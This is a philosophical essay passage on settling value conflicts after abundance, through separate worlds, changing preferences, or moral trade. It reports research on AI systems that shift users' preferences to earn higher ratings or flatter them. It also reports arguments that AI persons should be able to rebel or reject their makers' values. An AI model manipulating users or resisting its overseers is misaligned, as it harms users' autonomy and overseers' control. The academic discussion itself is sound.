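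Some merging of values would also still be necessary. Somebody must decide how much computing power each universe gets. This is a distributive conflict, so abundance should help, and Yampolskiy cites Bostrom's estimate that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of such universes. Wants that involve other people are harder to satisfy. The other inhabitants of a personal universe could be philosophical zombies, which behave exactly like people but have no experiences, but they would not satisfy a user who wants real friends. Yampolskiy would let people share a universe if they can agree on its values, with a "divorce" option in case they stop agreeing. He accepts that a shared universe would fit each of them less well. Rank among real people would also be as scarce in a simulation as anywhere else.

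Yampolskiy describes his scheme as strictly better for everyone except agents who value others being less satisfied. The exception needs to include agents who want others to live differently, even if they wish them no harm. The upper village wants the lower village to be sober, not miserable, and a private universe full of contented drinkers would frustrate that wish as thoroughly as it would frustrate a malicious one.

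### Near Earth and far away

The essay *Stratified Utopia* proposes dividing the cosmos by kind of value, regardless of who holds it. The region near Earth would go to mundane values and the distant galaxies to exotic ones. Mundane values, such as enjoying weekend parties, raising children and being admired by one's peers, concern familiar places and the fairly near future, and a human-sized quantity of resources satisfies them. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, are linear, meaning that twice the resources satisfy them twice as well, and they depend little on place or time. Most people hold some of each.

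In its sketch, life is stranger in worlds further from the centre. The innermost world is much like ours, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. Further out, people live for centuries. Beyond that they have mechanical bodies, and further still they live in simulations. Near the edge there may be nothing we would recognise as a person, only matter arranged to produce as much welfare as possible, perhaps in vast numbers of tiny euphoric minds.

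A small bargaining model explains why both sides might agree to this. Let *x* be the share of nearby resources that goes to the exotic side, and *y* its share of distant resources. The utilities are:

Mundane side: 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)

Exotic side: *x* + 100*y*

Each side cares a hundred times as much about one region as about the other.

| Division | *x* | *y* | Mundane side | Exotic side |
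|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions split equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Each side gets the region it prefers | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Each side gets the other region | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mundane side gets everything | 0 | 0 | 101 | 0 |

Suppose the two sides start from an equal split. The mundane side gives up its half of the distant resources, which it values at 0.5, and receives the exotic side's half of the nearby ones, which it values at 50. It gains 49.5, and so does the exotic side. Each then has 100 of the 101 it would get from owning everything.

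Two standard theories of bargaining lead to this division. The Nash solution is the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains, here 49.5 × 49.5, or about 2,450. If the mundane side kept 1% of the distant resources, it would gain 0.01 more and the exotic side would lose 1, which lowers the product to about 2,401. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, results in the same division.

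The whole gain comes from the difference in tastes. If both parties are mundane, each with utility 100*x* + *y*, their utilities add up to 101 however they divide things, so whatever one gains, the other loses. The model therefore offers a way to reconcile people who want galaxies with people who want a quiet life on Earth, but not two groups that want the same part of Earth.

How likely is such a future? *Stratified Utopia* puts it at about 5%, by multiplying rough estimates for four conditions:

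| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to whichever values care about them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values dominate, with comparable influence | 50% |
| The two still want different resources when the division happens | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

The essay calls the multiplication naive. In a later exchange with readers, its author gave a range of 5% to 10% and said that further thought could easily change it. The second condition fails if one set of values dominates, which might happen if people built an AI with alien goals that took most of the stars for itself. The third fails if mundane wants grow. An AI told to make as much money as possible would have a use for distant galaxies, and so would one serving someone who wants higher status than their neighbours. On status, the essay argues that people show off with expensive things rather than heavy ones,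 and that land near Earth would be far more expensive than stars.

Persistence rightly gets the lowest number, because the division lasts only if contracts hold over cosmic timescales or if defending a region is much easier than conquering it. Drexler's plan has the same weakness. One reader objected that the argument works backwards from an attractive picture, and that a war over values would probably end with the winner taking everything. The author conceded that the essay had started from that picture.

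### Sen's liberal paradox

All these schemes give each party the final say over its own world. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved that even a very weak right of this sort can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that society should prefer one outcome to another if everybody does. Sen had in mind personal matters, such as the colour of your walls or whether you sleep on your back or your belly, which he thought should be up to you even if a majority disagrees.

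Sen's illustration involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people called Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would enjoy even more seeing Prude forced to. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their rankings, from best to worst:

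- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.
- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.

The choice between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it concerns only Prude's own reading, so he has the right to decide it. He would rather not read it, so "nobody" beats "Prude". Lewd likewise has the right to choose between reading the book and leaving it unread, and he would rather read it, so "Lewd" beats "nobody". But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle "Prude" beats "Lewd". The social ranking is therefore circular, as Econlib explains. Whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it, either because one man has the right to decide between them or because both men prefer the other.

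Suppose that Prude and Lewd move to separate worlds and each has a copy of the book. There are now four possible outcomes. Their attitudes could easily produce these rankings, where 1 is best:

| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reads | 1 | 4 |
| Only Prude reads | 2 | 2 |
| Only Lewd reads | 3 | 3 |
| Both read | 4 | 1 |

Prude prefers not to read, whether or not Lewd reads, and Lewd prefers to read, whether or not Prude does. If each does as he likes in his own world, only Lewd reads. Both rank that outcome third and would have preferred that only Prude read. The second copy has not helped, and neither would putting them a billion light years apart, as long as each still cares what the other is doing.

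They could agree that Prude will read and Lewd will abstain. Each would then be tempted to cheat, and catching a cheat would require inspecting what people read in private.

The usual liberal response is to deny that the unanimous preference matters. Nozick says that just knowing nonconformists exist somewhere may make a person very unhappy, but that this does not count as harm and violates nobody's rights. He calls people "imperialistic utopians" if they oppose the framework as long as anyone disagrees with them, and he accepts that the framework cannot please them. Dworkin's proposal to ignore external preferences has the same effect. If Prude's and Lewd's wishes count only when they concern their own reading, then Lewd reads, Prude does not, and there is no conflict.

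In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004), Christian List argues that the paradox also affects the republican idea of freedom associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit. He also argues that some standard solutions, which restrict the preferences people may have, do not easily work for this idea of freedom.

The liberal response seems right in the case of the novel, since Lewd's reading merely offends Prude. But it means that separation overrides external preferences without changing them.

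### Children, holy places and cruelty

Slate Star Codex gives the example of a girl born on a conservative Christian island who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. Once she is old enough to ask for a free ticket, she can leave, but a young child may not know that other islands exist, or may believe that wanting to leave is wicked. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing. Every child must attend a class, taught by a UniGov representative, that describes the other communities and explains how to leave. Alexander says that no perfect solution exists and offers this as a practical one.

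The class is probably the best option available, but it interferes with the main reason many parents would join such an island, which is to bring up their children in the faith. Without the class, parents can raise a child to want only the life the parents chose, which comes close to what Nozick forbade the creators of imaginary worlds to do.

*Stratified Utopia*, by contrast, calls for firewalls that stop information about the distant worlds from reaching the nearer ones, so that ordinary life keeps its meaning and nobody tries to convert the people near Earth. By most standards of welfare, those people would live worse lives than people further out, and would not know it. The essay admits that this seems unjust, and suggests moving people outwards when they die, if they would endorse the move on reflection. But people can't ask to go to a place they have never heard of, so they have no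 real way to leave during their lives, and after they die somebody else has to judge what they would have wanted.

Holy places pose a different problem because they cannot be duplicated. *Stratified Utopia* counts attachment to Jerusalem, Mecca and the Ganges as a reason for optimism, since believers who want a particular place on Earth will not compete for galaxies. But the same attachment sets them against other believers who want that place, as the author acknowledged in reply to a reader. Some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple were never rebuilt on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Any gain for one group is an equal loss for the other, and no amount of territory elsewhere changes that.

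Personal universes would solve this problem only for some believers. Each could pray at a perfect replica of the shrine and forget that it was a replica, which would satisfy someone who wants the experience of praying there. But someone who wants the Temple to stand on that hill would not get what he wanted, even if he believed he had. If he knew about the plan beforehand, he could reasonably refuse.

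Cruelty is the most serious of these problems. Yampolskiy says that a personal universe need not be fair or free of apparent suffering, and that its user may be a malevolent actor. If the other inhabitants are zombies, nobody suffers. But if simulating a person convincingly requires a mind that feels, the scheme gives every user absolute power over a population that cannot leave. Preventing cruelty would require someone to look inside the universes, which is hard to reconcile with their privacy.

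A reader of *Stratified Utopia* raised a related objection. One person may see the natural world as a place of immense suffering, while another thinks that living in an environment wholly managed by AI would be a kind of torture. Neither can accept the other's utopia existing anywhere. The author replied that the scheme only has to work for values that people really hold. People most troubled by suffering in nature usually care about the total amount, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. The author had no good answer for someone who cared only whether any suffering existed on Earth, but thought such people rare.

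The reply works better for Earth than for the galaxies. A person who cares about the total amount of suffering will want a say over the places where most minds will live, but the scheme gives those places to parties with exotic values of every kind. Some of these parties may create suffering on an enormous scale, or may not mind creating it. Two exotic parties can also want the same galaxies for opposite purposes, and the bargaining model omits this conflict because it has only one mundane side and one exotic side.

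Nozick's reason for disregarding offended onlookers does not apply to victims. A common authority could step in on behalf of a being with rights whether or not anyone else was upset, but it would first have to know which beings have rights. In Nozick's model, the freedom to leave belongs to "rational" creatures. He explains in a footnote that he means beings with whatever properties give humans their full rights, but he does not say there what those properties are. Even if the two villages moved to different planets, they would still need a common answer on whether an animal or a simulated servant is entitled to leave.

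## The case for changing what people want

A second valley would give the lower village a place to drink in peace, but the upper village would still want the lower village to be sober. This conflict ends only if the drinkers stop wanting to drink or the upper village stops caring whether they do.

### Wants that wealth cannot satisfy

Some wants conflict no matter how many goods there are. If a thousand people each want the other 999 to obey them, at least 999 will be disappointed. Shulman and Bostrom call the pleasure people take in relative status or power over others "structurally scarce". The wish to see a rival fail is even harder to satisfy, because general prosperity helps the rival too.

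A simulated kingdom won't satisfy a would-be ruler who wants to rule his actual neighbours. He might settle for real minds that enjoy obeying, but then somebody has to design what those minds want. This is also preference modification, applied to the subjects instead of the ruler.

The other main argument is about danger. The philosophers Persson and Savulescu point out that humans can now wipe out life on Earth, and argue that technological progress increases the danger because it is easier to harm than to benefit. They think traditional moral education is probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe, so they favour moral bioenhancement, which means improving people's moral motivation by biological means such as drugs or genetic selection.

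Suppose that each year, one in ten million people would use a weapon that could kill everyone if they had it. If a million people have such a weapon, the chance that somebody uses it that year is about 10%. If ten million have it, the chance is about 63%. Cheap production could easily increase the number of people who have one, but better motives would lower the proportion willing to use it. If that proportion fell to one in a hundred million, the chance with ten million armed people would drop back to about 10%.

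Moral bioenhancement is a demanding proposal because the danger comes from a tiny minority. A treatment that made almost everyone kinder but missed that minority would not reduce the danger. Critics also doubt that great harm is easier to cause than great benefit, and they worry that moral bioenhancement would undermine human freedom. Its defenders can answer that if people's motives stay as they are, the alternative may be drastic restrictions on everyone's freedom. That reply seems fair, though it assumes that the treatment would reach the dangerous minority.

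### From argument to design

Some ways of changing what people want leave them more choice than others, and argument leaves them the most. A preacher who tells the upper village that drunkenness is between the drinker and God gives the villagers reasons they can think over and reject.

Children don't choose their upbringing, and it starts before they can weigh reasons, although most later meet people who were raised differently. Contact between hostile groups influences adults, more by letting them get to know each other than by argument. Therapy reaches further into a person's feelings, but usually at that person's request. Trials can measure how well each of these methods works.

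Drugs and genetic changes can alter people's feelings without persuading them through reasons. One candidate is the hormone oxytocin, which researchers have linked to trust. An adult can stop taking a drug, but a genetic change made before birth happens without the person's consent. Shulman and Bostrom describe a concern that such detailed control over a child's inclinations would be wrong in itself, even if safe and equally available, because it bypasses the child's mind and will. For adults, they mention a different risk, that a radical enough change would destroy the person's identity. The most extreme option is to design a new mind and choose all of its initial wants.

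This ranking is only rough. A pill that a man takes to control his own temper may be less of an intrusion than ten years of propaganda. An example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, retold in *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024), helps explain why. Ann is an industrious graduate student, and Beth is a more relaxed one who is thriving in her own way. The dean hypnotises Beth so that she becomes psychologically just like Ann. The two women now want the same things, but only Ann's wants seem fully her own. If so, we cannot judge a change only by the wants it produces.

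Mele argues that the dean compelled Beth, because hypnosis bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life and left her with desires she could not, in practice, get rid of. Bales instead considers an influence illegitimate when it disrespects the person's agency. The pill passes both tests, since the man chose to take it and can stop. A preacher who knowingly lies to the upper village seems to fail Bales's test, even though he uses only words.

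### Owning the shrine and keeping others out

Which desire people lose also matters. Each village wants to worship at the shrine and to keep the other village out. Suppose using the shrine is worth 10 to a village, and the other village's use of it is worth −8. The numbers represent only the strength of these desires, since neither village would trade the shrine for anything. Each cell gives the value to the upper village, then to the lower one.

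| Who uses the shrine | Both wishes intact | Neither wants to own it | Neither wants to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper village only | 10, −8 | 0, −8 | 10, 0 |
| Lower village only | −8, 10 | −8, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Both | 2, 2 | −8, −8 | 10, 10 |
| Nobody | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The conflict would end if both villages stopped wanting to own the shrine, or if both stopped wanting to keep each other out. If they gave up only the wish to own it, they would both be content only when the shrine stood empty. Giving up the wish to exclude each other would instead let both pray there, and each would have everything it could have had as sole owner.

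Changing what only one side wants does less to resolve the conflict. If the upper village alone stops wanting to own the shrine, it still resents the lower village's presence there, so the quarrel continues even though the upper village no longer has any use for the shrine. If the upper village alone stops wanting to exclude the other, it will happily share, but the lower village would still rather have the shrine to itself.

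The example has limits. Two faiths that each want their own building on the same spot are in conflict even if neither minds the other's worship. Some believers also think that the presence of outsiders defiles a holy place, so they would have to change their faith to give up the wish to exclude others.

### Sour grapes and the inner citadel

The empty shrine illustrates an old worry about changing wants, which is that people who cannot get what they want can avoid disappointment by ceasing to want it. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called this a retreat to the "inner citadel". A want that shrinks to fit what is available is called an adaptive preference, as when the fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour.

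If wants adapt like this, contentment is poor evidence that people are living well, and the weaker party in a conflict will probably do most of the adapting. Bales discusses the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife wholly devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he likes and invites the guests he wants to see. The marriage may be free of conflict, but only because she puts her own interests aside.

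But many changes are not like this. The fox has a false belief about the grapes, whereas a villager who no longer minds who else prays at the shrine need not believe anything false. One can also test a change by removing the obstacle and seeing whether the want comes back. If the upper village gave up its ornamental ponds in a drought and dug them again as soon as a reservoir opened, its people had only resigned themselves. The test can miss a habit that outlasts its cause, as the wife's devotion might, so it also helps to ask how the change began.

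Once water is cheap, there is little excuse for persuading people to want less of it. The wish to rule one's neighbours is different, because no amount of wealth could satisfy it for everyone, and giving it up leaves the neighbours free. The worry about sour grapes is therefore a strong objection to changing people's preferences to save on ordinary goods, but a much weaker objection to changing their wish to dominate.

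### Who decides whose wants change?

Andersson's (2014) objection to moral enhancement is that if people are too morally deficient to deal with the dangers they face, those same people would have to decide how to improve themselves. The objection appears in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, a guest post on Oxford's practical ethics blog that responds to Persson and Savulescu's book *Unfit for the Future*.

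The objection does not defeat the case for changing what people want, because people often recognise their own failings. A drinker who cannot resist alcohol can still ask a friend to lock it away. But this reply works best for people who volunteer to change, and someone who would gladly kill everyone is unlikely to do so.

Compulsory treatment would need an authority to decide which motives are defective. The villages would disagree about whether to treat the lower village's love of drink or the upper village's desire to pry into other people's homes, and each could sincerely call its own proposal moral enhancement. Whichever side won could also make everyone else approve of the result, so their later approval would be weak evidence that the treatment was right.

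It would be fairer if both villages changed. Each could agree to give up its wish to exclude the other, provided the other did the same. But neither would want to go first, and each would need a way to check that the other had really given up its wish.

### Judging by old wants or new ones

Suppose the upper village had the shrine to itself before the change. Sharing it is a fall from 10 to 2 if judged by the village's old wants, but no loss if judged by its new ones. Whether the change was good for the village therefore depends on which set of wants we should judge it by.

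The same problem arises for AI systems that are supposed to serve people's preferences but can also influence those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an AI that acts in a series of steps. Each action can change both the world and the user's "cognitive state", meaning the preferences, beliefs and emotions that determine how the user scores what happens. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best by the standards of every cognitive state the user could end up in.

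The main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. He hates the first dose and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later dose at +100. Three doses therefore total +100, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, even though the original Bob would have wanted it never to start.

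Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that an AI might use, and they find a serious weakness in each.

| Standard | Whose scoring counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user at each moment | Rewards making users easier to please |
| Final | The user at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The user at the start | Can lock in old wants or lead to a life the user hates |
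| Natural shifts | The user as they would have become without the AI | Cannot aim at anything better, and can still allow bad influence |
| Constrained real-time | The user at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | The user now, ignoring the future | Influence can pay off at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged | One set of wants picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
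| Unambiguous desirability | Every state the user could reach | May allow only inaction |

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why relying on the user's original wants is less safe than it sounds. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he can't stand being a poet once he becomes one.

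Carroll and colleagues think that some existing systems already come close to following these standards. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are close to the real-time standard. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers is close to the final standard, which may help to explain why chatbots flatter. They also prove that, in a simple class of cases with a one-way change of wants, a long enough planning horizon always makes influence worthwhile under the real-time standard if the changed user gives higher scores on average. This is because the loss from changing someone is limited, while the gain continues at every later step. Planning only one step ahead does not solve the problem either, because clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

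Unambiguous desirability, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious standard. An AI may follow a plan only if the user, in every state they could reach, would judge it at least as good in expectation as the AI doing nothing. If several plans qualify, the AI picks one for which no other qualifying plan would be judged better in some states and worse in none.

In the shrine example, suppose the feud has kept both villages away, so that inaction is worth 0. If both then lose their wish to exclude the other, sharing is worth 2 by their old wants and 10 by their new ones, so the change passes this standard if these are the only possible states. But the standard protects whoever is ahead at the start. If the upper village already has the shrine to itself, the change fails, because sharing is a loss of 8 by its old wants.

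It also becomes stricter as technology improves. Suppose a drug could make the villagers indifferent to worship while leaving their resentment intact. In that state they would score sharing at −8, so the drug's existence would make the plan fail even if nobody intended to use it. If people could edit their desires freely, almost every plan would face an objection from some possible self, and only inaction would pass.

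One possible solution is to give weight to what people want to want. A smoker may crave cigarettes but wish he did not, and helping him lose the craving seems very different from converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent such wishes. Approval in advance, from someone who understands the change, is better evidence than approval afterwards, which even the converted Bob would give. But advance approval is not enough, since Derek might knowingly choose the life he will come to hate.

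Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People manage to help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of how best to do it, and the researchers hope AI systems can learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

### New minds and cheap happiness

A new mind has no earlier wants to override, so the question of whether to satisfy its old or new preferences does not arise in the same way. Its designers could also choose wants that are so easy to satisfy that the mind would hardly ever come into conflict with anyone. Shulman and Bostrom give the examples of wanting there to be at least fourteen stars and wanting somebody to press a particular red button at least once.

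Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. One way to make such a being is to give it wants that take few resources to satisfy. Another is to make it a digital mind, which takes few resources to keep alive.

Digital minds might also feel more pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave humans stronger pains than pleasures because an animal can lose its whole future in a few moments in a fire, which is far more than it can gain from any single meal. Designers could remove this imbalance, along with the boredom that dulls repeated pleasures.

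An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates two claims. Digital minds may collectively outweigh humans because there are so many of them, but that does not show that any one of them benefits more than a human would. Limiting the number of digital minds would address the first problem but not the second.

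Minds that are easy to please may also need a lot of resources to be fully satisfied. A digital mind on faster hardware could fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom expect the benefit to grow almost in proportion to spending on hardware until speeds approach the limits of technology. Until then, such a mind could have a nearly linear preference for resources, and would keep competing for them long after a human had enough. The design of digital minds could therefore make conflict much rarer or much worse.

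To protect humans, Shulman and Bostrom consider building digital minds that reliably support human property and privileges. They compare this with genetically engineering children to respect their elders, which many people would reject, but they see two differences. Programmers have no natural default to leave in place, since they must give the mind some preferences. And the implanted preference might suppress an engineered child's deeper wishes, while a digital mind could be more unified. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a "light touch" preference that leaves the mind free to pursue its own aims.

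### Should anyone build happy servants?

The philosopher Steve Petersen goes further and defends building minds that love to serve. In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), he imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes people to order. One button makes an ordinary human being, which seems no worse than fertility treatment. Another makes someone who takes unusual pleasure in mathematics, and another someone who loves helping others. The last buttons make people who delight in looking after your children or folding your laundry.

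Petersen's main argument compares an evolved person with a designed copy. In the distant future, natural selection could produce people born with a passion for mathematics or for helping others, and nobody would say they lacked freedom. The machine could make an exact molecular copy of such a person today, and it would be odd if the copy were less free than the original only because somebody had designed it. Petersen then argues that a love of laundry is no different, since how freely people pursue a desire does not depend on what the desire is for.

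He also denies that we would be using these people merely as a means, because they would be pursuing their own ends. If reasoning led them to stop loving laundry, it would be wrong to make them continue doing it. If people stopped wearing clothes and the laundry ran out, we would owe it to them to dirty some clothes for them to wash.

One objection is that a life of laundry may be less fulfilling than a life of sculpture. Petersen replies that the launderer has no complaint, because pressing the sculptor's button would have created a different person. It may be wrong to make the launderer instead of the sculptor, but he sees nothing wrong with making both, since we do not generally object to adding good lives to the world just because better ones are possible. He admits that he sometimes still feels there is "something ethically fishy" about all this.

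A willing servant, in Bales's sense, has no desires except those connected with serving. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and it stops wanting to if the human changes his mind. Bales argues that a being whose desires are wholly derivative in this way lacks self-respect and does not govern itself. He also rejects the argument from duplicates, because he thinks the history of a desire matters, as it did for Ann and Beth.

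Petersen compares his servants to Labradors, which breeders shaped to enjoy fetching. Bales answers that Labradors have many other desires, and often want to keep fetching long after their owners have had enough. Bales responds to the point that the servant would otherwise not exist with a case from Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child only to sell it into slavery. The child may be better off than if it had never existed, but the couple still act wrongly.

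The example of the slave child seems a strong answer to the claim that nobody can be wronged by being created with a life worth living. It is weaker as a comparison with Petersen's launderer, because the child has wants that slavery will frustrate and the launderer has no such wants. Bales's case against the launderer must therefore rest on autonomy and self-respect, and he accepts that he may be wrongly applying human standards to very different minds.

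Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, illustrate the point about self-respect with a talking cow from one of Douglas Adams's novels. The cow has a humanlike mind and wants nothing more than for the diners to eat it. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that its designers wronged it by making it value its life less than somebody's dinner. They propose that any AI with a moral status like ours should have an appropriate sense of its own value.

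Schwitzgebel and Garza find another case harder. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose builders designed it to want to dive into the Sun for science, and it does so joyfully. Second Probe grows up in a robot family, goes to school, considers other careers and eventually makes the same choice. By then the two differ only in their memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more its own because it had a chance to reflect and change its mind. They conclude that AI able to reflect on its values as humans do should get time to explore and possibly reject the values its makers gave it. Petersen's argument from duplicates depends on the claim that such a history doesn't matter, which is probably the main point of disagreement between the two sides.

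In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that if AI systems are persons, they should be able to put their own interests first, and even to rebel if humans oppress them badly enough. Petersen had compared his servants to people who choose to wash dishes for a living. Schwitzgebel replies that such employees are serving their own interests, and mentions a man at his university who has happily cleaned up the student cafeteria since the 1980s. He concedes that classical utilitarians will probably disagree with him, because they care only about pleasure and suffering, and a world full of delighted servants contains a great deal of pleasure.

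Pruss (2026) makes the broadest objection. He argues that making a person for any purpose of ours treats that person as a mere means, even if the purpose is for them to live freely. On his view, designing a person's basic aims is a form of control that nobody has a right to. But Shulman and Bostrom seem right that a programmer has to choose some aims, so this is an argument against making digital persons at all.

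Some objections to servility do not apply to minds with modest wants of their own. A mind that loves mathematics and needs only a little electricity need not defer to anybody, and Bales's complaint about derivative desires does not apply to it. On Mele's account, it would still lack autonomy if it could never stop loving mathematics. Schwitzgebel and Garza would want it to have the chance to stop, but its makers could not then guarantee that it would remain content with so little. They acknowledge that AI with this freedom would be less useful and more dangerous than AI with fixed values, and that it might be wise never to build such AI.

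## The case for bargaining with values as they are

The upper village could also pay the lower village to stop drinking. Nobody would have to move or change what they want, and at the right price both villages would prefer the deal to the quarrel. People who favor bargains like this usually expect that abundance and persuasion won't resolve every conflict, and that people who still disagree will have to negotiate the rest.

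Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make this case about the far future in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the Forethought essay that the idea of resource-compatible values comes from. They doubt that people will come to share the same values, even with plenty of time and excellent advice. Almost everyone now favours health, wealth and freedom, but largely because these are useful for almost any aim. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want can both support curing a disease. With far better technology, the first might want to turn people into permanently blissful beings who hardly want anything, and the second would see little good in that. The essay compares moral reflection to a walk. People who start from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but not after a hundred miles.

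People whose values have diverged might not come to agree even with the help of superintelligent advisers. If there is a correct morality, it could be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there isn't, there is little reason to expect people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways to reach the same conclusions.

Wealth does not obviously make people generous either. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. But billionaires reinvest most of their income, which weakens this evidence. Forethought guesses in a footnote to the same essay that giving makes up 20% to 50% of what they spend.

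### Trading over moral differences

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering, and she gives about $100 a year to fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor, thinks animals do not matter morally, and eats meat because it is convenient. Without either changing the other's moral views, they agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty for as long as he eats no meat. Paul thinks he is getting several hundred dollars a year to poor people in exchange for a small inconvenience. Victoria thinks she has roughly doubled her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

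Moral trade can work even when the parties are direct opponents. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Since the two gifts would roughly cancel out, they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead, a charity they both like. The trade can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other. Each would then see the two campaign gifts together as worth $500 to their own side, so sending $2,000 to Oxfam is better as long as they value a dollar to Oxfam at more than a quarter of a dollar to their own campaign.

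Ord defines moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in moral views, so it also includes cases where one side gains only money, like the payment to the lower village. Such payments give bargaining an advantage over separation because they can satisfy the upper village's wish about the drinking without overriding anybody, while a second valley leaves that wish unmet.

Such deals are rare. Websites helped thousands of Americans in different states swap votes in the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections, and a federal appeals court later ruled the practice legal. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to pair donations to the two main parties and send equal amounts from each side to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades, probably because of unresolved legal questions.

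Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust, for two reasons. Paul might break his promise, though Victoria could check on him or insure against this by having him put down a deposit. He might also have given up meat anyway, in which case Victoria gets nothing in return for her side of the trade. Even Paul may not know whether he would have. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts unbreakable and negotiation extremely easy. That would deal with broken promises, but Victoria still wouldn't know what Paul would have done without the contract.

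### What the parties have to exchange

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik shows why even bitter rivals might prefer a deal to fighting. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of winning control of the future, so if victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 to each. But the ecologists care more about diversity and large animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. Each side might value this deal at 60, which is more than it expects from fighting.

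The extra 10 arises because both sides can satisfy their most important priorities first. An agent with increasing returns to resources would rather gamble. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If all the matter available is *M*, a 50% chance of getting everything is worth *M*²/2, but a guaranteed half is worth only *M*²/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

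The terms of a deal depend on what each side could get without one, so the stronger side gets more. Tomasik accepts this as unavoidable. In his example, the wild animals take no part in the bargaining and get only what the welfarists are strong enough to demand for them.

Forethought describes several differences that would still make trade worthwhile in a technologically advanced society. One is that the parties may care about different places. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human future and a minority wants the greatest possible total wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each would have almost everything it wanted. *Stratified Utopia* divides the cosmos on the same principle. A small minority might secure such a deal because the distant galaxies matter so little to everyone else.

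The parties may also differ in patience. A group that mainly wants to help people now alive could take more resources early and leave later ones to a group that does not mind waiting. Or they may differ in attitude to risk. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that ten distant galaxies are free of aliens and available to settle. Someone with a linear preference values a claim to all ten as much as two certain galaxies, so they would give up one certain galaxy for it. Someone who needs only one galaxy would rather have the certain one.

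Instead of dividing resources, the parties can devote all of them to a hybrid good, which serves both sets of values. Suppose two groups each own half of all resources, and each would value having everything used in its own way at 100. If each group uses its half separately, each gets 50. If they instead build a single society that each considers 90% as good as its ideal, like the one that was both blissful and wise, each gets 90. Both groups do better with a hybrid good than with an equal split whenever each considers it more than half as good as its own ideal.

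### When both sides want everything

These gains shrink when both parties have linear preferences and don't care where or when they get their resources. Every galaxy is then worth the same to both, so they have nothing to swap and only a hybrid good can help. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that if each party owns one galaxy and they find a use for both galaxies that is 99.999% ideal for each, each has only doubled what it had. A hundredfold gain would require a good that is nearly ideal by a hundred different standards.

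Even a doubling may be too much to hope for. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that the very best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all the others. It cites a preliminary survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. The survey is only weak evidence about the value of different uses of galaxies. But if the general claim is right, a group could lose more than half the value by accepting a small departure from its ideal, and a hybrid good would then be worse than splitting the resources.

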